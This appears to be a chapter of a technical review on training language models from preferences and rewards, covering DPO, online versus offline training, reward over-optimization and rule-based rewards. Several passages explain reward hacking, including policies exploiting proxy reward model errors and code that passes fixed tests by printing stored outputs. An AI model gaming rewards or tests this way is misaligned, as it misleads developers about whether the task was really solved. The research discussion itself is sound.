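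OpenAI's backflip is therefore the only case here with a time for both methods, two hours for writing the reward by hand and less than one for the comparisons. A better test would randomly assign people with similar experience to write a reward or answer comparisons for the same task, give both groups the same number of hours and the same computing budget, and score the agents with blind ratings.

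## Language models: learned, simulated and rule-based rewards

Developers of language models learn a reward from human comparisons when the quality of an answer is a matter of judgment, and write rules when a program can check whether the answer is correct. In most experiments, training works better if the model keeps producing new answers, even when no person labels them. But if training optimizes a learned reward too strongly, the answers eventually get worse, which is one reason to prefer rules in subjects such as mathematics.

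### From clips to answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The judge compares two complete answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

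Producing another answer takes only computation. The environment just adds the chosen token to the text, so the agent doesn't have to learn how the environment responds. A program can also return to the same prompt any number of times, whereas a robot arm has to be reset.

Training starts from a reference model that already writes sensible text, and a penalty keeps the new policy π close to it. The policy should maximise

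average reward − β KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers *y* that the new policy gives to prompts *x*. If the reference model gives two answers with probability 0.5 each and the new policy gives them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12, the divergence is 0.33. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

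### Direct preference optimization

The standard method first fits a reward model and then trains the policy on it by reinforcement learning, often with PPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both in one step. The derivation of their method, DPO, starts from a known result about the penalised objective. For any reward *r*, the best policy is

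π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) would be expensive to calculate, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The loss for an answer y₁ that the judge preferred to y₂ is then

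loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(L₁ − L₂)))], where L = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives them with probabilities 0.88 and 0.12. These probabilities determine the difference in reward, since 0.5 × log(0.88/0.12) is 1, so fitting the policy to the labels replaces fitting a reward model. Contrastive preference learning uses a similar substitution for robots.

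The usual form of DPO is offline. Its loss is computed from a fixed set of labeled pairs and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to those answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate new answers during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO for sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

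### Whether new answers help

Later studies mostly found that online methods do better than offline ones. Here, "online" usually means that the policy generates new answers during training and a reward model labels them. The human comparisons used to train that reward model were all collected before the policy's training began. In robotics terms, both the online and offline methods in such studies use offline feedback, and they differ in whether the agent can act during training.

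*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same loss function, IPO, a relative of DPO. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters, rather than people, labeled the pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a policy directly on these labels. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labeled the policy's new answers. The golden model also judged the final policies.

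Online training reached a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, because the researchers had tried many settings for the offline method and only one for the online method. They then tested five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
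|---|---|---|
| Online training covers more varied answers | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on data from Chatbot Arena |
| The offline answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished online policy | The win rate stayed low |
| A separate preference model ranks answers more accurately | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | The separate model was more accurate, but better-ranking offline policies did not write better answers |
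| The loss, which contrasts two answers, causes the problem | Imitate the better answer in each pair instead | A gap remained, except on the Chatbot Arena data |
| The policy is too small | Increase it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative because offline training on the same pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run, so only the order can account for the difference. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers need to come from roughly the current policy. Coverage still mattered in some cases. With the imitation loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

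Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies became better at ranking the original pairs, with 60–70% accuracy, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. During offline training, even the preferred answers became less likely. The loss can fall even when both answers in a pair lose probability. If the preferred answer drops from 0.10 to 0.05 and the other from 0.10 to 0.01, the loss falls because the preferred answer is now five times as likely as the other. The 0.14 of probability they lose moves to answers that nobody compared.

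### Probability on answers nobody compared

Song, Swamy and colleagues (*The Importance of Online Data*, 2024) prove that DPO can fail when its comparisons leave out some possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives each of two equally good answers half the time and never gives a third. The best policy keeps these probabilities. A policy with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 fits every comparison of the first two answers just as well as the best policy does. With β = 1, the rewards it implies for them are wrong by only about 0.1. But its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because it sometimes gives the third answer.

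The two-stage method would avoid this policy because it calculates the penalty on answers that the policy itself writes. Song and colleagues prove that its divergence is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. The reference model then has to cover only the policies within that distance, whereas DPO needs it to cover every possible policy. For both methods, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

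C √ε,

where ε is the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's answers, and C is the largest ratio between the probability that one of these policies gives an answer and the probability that the reference model gives it.

The guarantee for the two-stage method can still be weak, because a small KL divergence doesn't rule out a large probability ratio. At a divergence of only 1, an answer with a probability of 0.1 could be about 22,000 times as likely as before. If the reward model's output had no limit, the two-stage method would also fail on the same three-answer example. Zhan and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm needs the data to cover only one good policy, but Song and colleagues think it requires too much computation for language models.

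HyPO keeps the DPO loss on the recorded pairs and adds a KL penalty calculated on new, unlabeled answers. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5% with HyPO, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. No reward model labeled the new answers, so the gain came from the penalty alone. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO, which suggests that the penalty accounts for only part of the online advantage.

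### Judging is easier than writing

The remaining part is puzzling because a reward model trained on the original comparisons adds no information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the one-stage and two-stage methods lead to the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, they found a gap between the two methods.

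They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using DPO for both offline and online training. For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair. The reward model and the offline policy started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same human comparisons. Online training still had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher at every dataset size tested. Adding new posts nearly tripled the number of pairs for online training but made almost no difference.

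Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy, so it takes fewer examples to learn. In their maze analogy, a route can be judged by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy must specify which way to turn in every cell. The two-stage method learns the reward model first and then only has to consider policies that are optimal for a simple reward model. Training a policy directly on the labels requires learning the more complex function from the same data.

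Two experiments tested this by making judging about as hard as writing. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and online training added about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a reference summary. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference summary, and anyone who knows it could copy it. Online training did not help, although another pass of offline training raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

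The results fit the explanation better than the alternatives, but they all come from summarisation. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any method to improve. The explanation may also apply to robots. In Choi and colleagues' tests, two methods without a separate reward model did worse than the standard method when all were given the same labels.

### How fresh the answers need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained a model on answers written by a copy of it, and varied how often they updated the copy. Offline DPO never updated it, so every answer came from the starting model. Online DPO updated it after each training step, and semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also tested GRPO, an online method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

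All experiments started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the final answers in mathematics, and an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the chat answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on Math500 and results on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The mathematics and chat results come from separate training runs.

| Training method | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
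| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Updating less often than every step preserved most of the gain. In mathematics, updating every 100 steps led to 58.9%, as good as online DPO. On Arena-Hard, updating every 10 steps did less well than online DPO when judged by GPT-4o, but about as well when judged by GPT-4-1106. Less frequent updates let several machines generate answers in parallel while training continues.

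This comparison isolates the effect of the answers' age better than the earlier ones, because the labels come from the same source in every version. In mathematics, the labels are based on the known correct answer, so each new answer gets a new and usually correct label, as when a synthetic oracle keeps judging a robot during training. The chat experiment relied on a fixed reward model with a bias towards long answers, and the answers grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues partly corrected for this by adjusting for length when they chose which version of each model to test. They tested only one starting model, so the results may differ for larger or newer ones.

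### Gold reward models and over-optimization

An agent trained on a frozen reward model can exploit its errors, as happened in several Atari games. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers, because the measurements would have required a very large number of human labels.

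1. The gold model scored pairs of answers and labeled the one with the higher score as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 were kept for testing.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on the other 90,000.
3. They optimised a language model against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.
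4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

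| Number of answers | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers is worse here than choosing from 1,000, because the additional search mostly finds answers that the proxy overrates. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it also held with 60,000.

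Random error in the proxy alone would not produce this decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer with a proxy score 4 above average then has an expected gold score only 2 above average. The proxy exaggerates the improvement, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Since the gold score fell, the proxies must have had another kind of error, such as overrating unusual answers.

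Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but reusing the same ones four times did not. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Their formulas therefore can't predict how many comparisons a developer needs to reach a given gold score.

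Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-*n* does for a similar improvement, so they advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. This makes Tang and colleagues' comparison at equal divergence less convincing than their finding that online training reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. HyPO's policies stayed closer to the starting model than DPO's did, so stopping DPO earlier might give some of the same advantage.

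Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace gold scores. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. According to the 2026 paper, pessimism and combining several reward models can reduce over-optimization.

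A gold reward model has the same limits as other error-free oracles. Its judgments are consistent, and in this study it had the same architecture as the proxies, which may have made it easier to imitate than people are. If it has flaws of its own, such as overrating confident answers, then answers that exploit those flaws get higher gold scores.

### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model which of two answers is better. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating learning from human feedback, uses language models as simulated annotators in this way. Unlike a gold reward model, this kind of judge needs no reward training, and developers can change its standards by rewriting its instructions.

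The choice of judge can change which method looks best. On Arena-Hard, Lanchantin and colleagues scored the same models with two versions of GPT-4:

| Judge | Online DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-1106 | 60.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 54.3 |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either row, so chance in the scoring is unlikely to explain the reversal. If people on the whole preferred one of these models, at least one judge got the order wrong. On AlpacaEval, the offline DPO model won 53% of its comparisons with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and 39% with GPT-4o.

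Experiments are harder to interpret when the same language model supplies the labels and scores the result, because training can exploit the model's biases without lowering the score. GPT-4o did both in Swamy and colleagues' test with two-word summaries. In their main experiment, people supplied the labels, and online training also did better on a measure that didn't use GPT-4o, so their central result doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

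*Diverging Preferences* found that people also disagree about answers, so no judge could match every annotator. Collecting many labels averages out random disagreement but not a shared bias. Researchers could look for such a bias by giving people and the language model the same pairs and checking whether the model disagrees with people mainly when one answer is longer or sounds more confident. High overall agreement could hide this pattern, and a policy trained on the labels would tend to exploit the bias.

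### Rewards that check the answer

For some prompts, a program can check whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference. Lanchantin and colleagues used a checker that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same number. For code, the program runs the model's solution on test cases. These rule-based rewards are designed by hand, and most are sparse, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

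Sparse rewards left the Lego-stacking arm with nothing to learn from, because it almost never succeeded by accident. A language model starts with much more relevant ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already solved 34% of the test problems from NuminaMath before it was trained on that collection. If two of eight answers to a problem are correct, the average reward across all eight is 0.25. GRPO gives the correct answers an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25, so the correct ones become more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. In Lanchantin and colleagues' combined training on mathematics and chat, this happened with roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch.

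DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason through problems before it answers, is a prominent example of training on such rules. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers the model, describes rewards for correct answers, for using the required format and for keeping to one language. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for this stage because long training could have led to reward hacking. This concern is reasonable, since the gold score in Gao and colleagues' curves falls once optimisation against a learned reward goes too far. The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also evaluates the model with a rule-based grader, which uses software to recognise equivalent mathematical expressions.

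A rule has no fitting errors to exploit, but it can still reward the wrong thing:

- On a multiple-choice question with four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. Lanchantin and colleagues removed these questions for that reason.
- A wrong reference answer rewards the mistake and penalises the correct solution. They also removed computer-generated problems, which may have wrong references.
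- A program can pass three fixed tests by recognising the three inputs and printing the stored outputs, without solving the problem for any other input.

A designer can fix the last case by adding hidden or randomly generated tests, but as with other hand-designed rewards, somebody first has to notice the loophole. Besides the rule, mathematics training needs a reference answer for every problem. Lanchantin and colleagues could draw on about 260,000 problems that already had one. They left out proofs, which a program can't check by comparing final answers.

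Rules don't cover most of what people ask a chat assistant for, such as advice or a summary, because these requests have no single correct answer. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same starting model with online DPO on mathematics, chat, or both. The chat scores are again from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Reward | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 |
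| Mathematics | Rule | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat | Learned | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both together | Rule and learned | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics, then chat | Rule, then learned | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | Learned, then rule | 54.7 | 71.9 |

Training on the learned reward alone made the model much worse at mathematics, and training on the rule alone helped little with chat. With both rewards, the model kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and did slightly better at chat. The two-stage runs had the highest chat scores, but the runs used different amounts of data, so the order of training may not be the cause.

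DeepSeek-R1's training also combined the two kinds of reward. After the reasoning stage and another round of supervised training, a final stage of reinforcement learning added preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety and kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning. According to the survey, this was feasible only because the model's reasoning was already well established.

### What carries over to control tasks

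Over-optimization occurs in both language modelling and robotics, but Gao and colleagues' formulas are less useful for robots. The formulas are based on distance from a competent starting policy, but a robot that learns from scratch starts with random behaviour and must move far from it to do anything useful. The closest equivalent in robotics is training on a fixed dataset, where algorithms keep the agent near the recorded behaviour.

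The benefit of new behaviour probably carries over to a real robot arm too, but the behaviour takes longer to collect. A language model can write 25 more summaries in seconds, while the arm has to make 25 more attempts. Those attempts can also teach the arm about its environment, because hitting a block shows where the block goes, whereas adding a token to a text reveals nothing new about the environment. Swamy and colleagues' argument that new samples contain no new information therefore doesn't apply to an agent that is still learning how its environment works.

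Their explanation of why a separate reward model helps seems more general. In the block-pushing task, the distance between the block and the target is a simple function, while a policy has to control seven joints and handle contact between the gripper and the block. So a reward model should need fewer comparisons than a policy trained directly on the labels. The advantage should shrink on tasks where judging the behaviour is as hard as producing it.

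Reward models for language models can need more comparisons than those for simulated robots. In 2017, 700 comparisons were enough for the simulated robots, whose tasks had rewards defined by simple formulas, but Gao and colleagues' reward models learned little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons of answers to a broad range of prompts.

Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online results resemble *B-Pref*'s finding that the exact schedule of labels mattered little on most tasks. They suggest that a robot's judge could work in batches. But a program labeled all the language model's new answers, so the experiment doesn't show how long a policy can train safely between sessions with a human judge.

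Rule-based rewards transfer most easily to robot tasks where success is as easy to check as the answer to a sum. Push's sparse reward is already such a rule, but checking it on a real table requires a camera or other sensor to locate the block.
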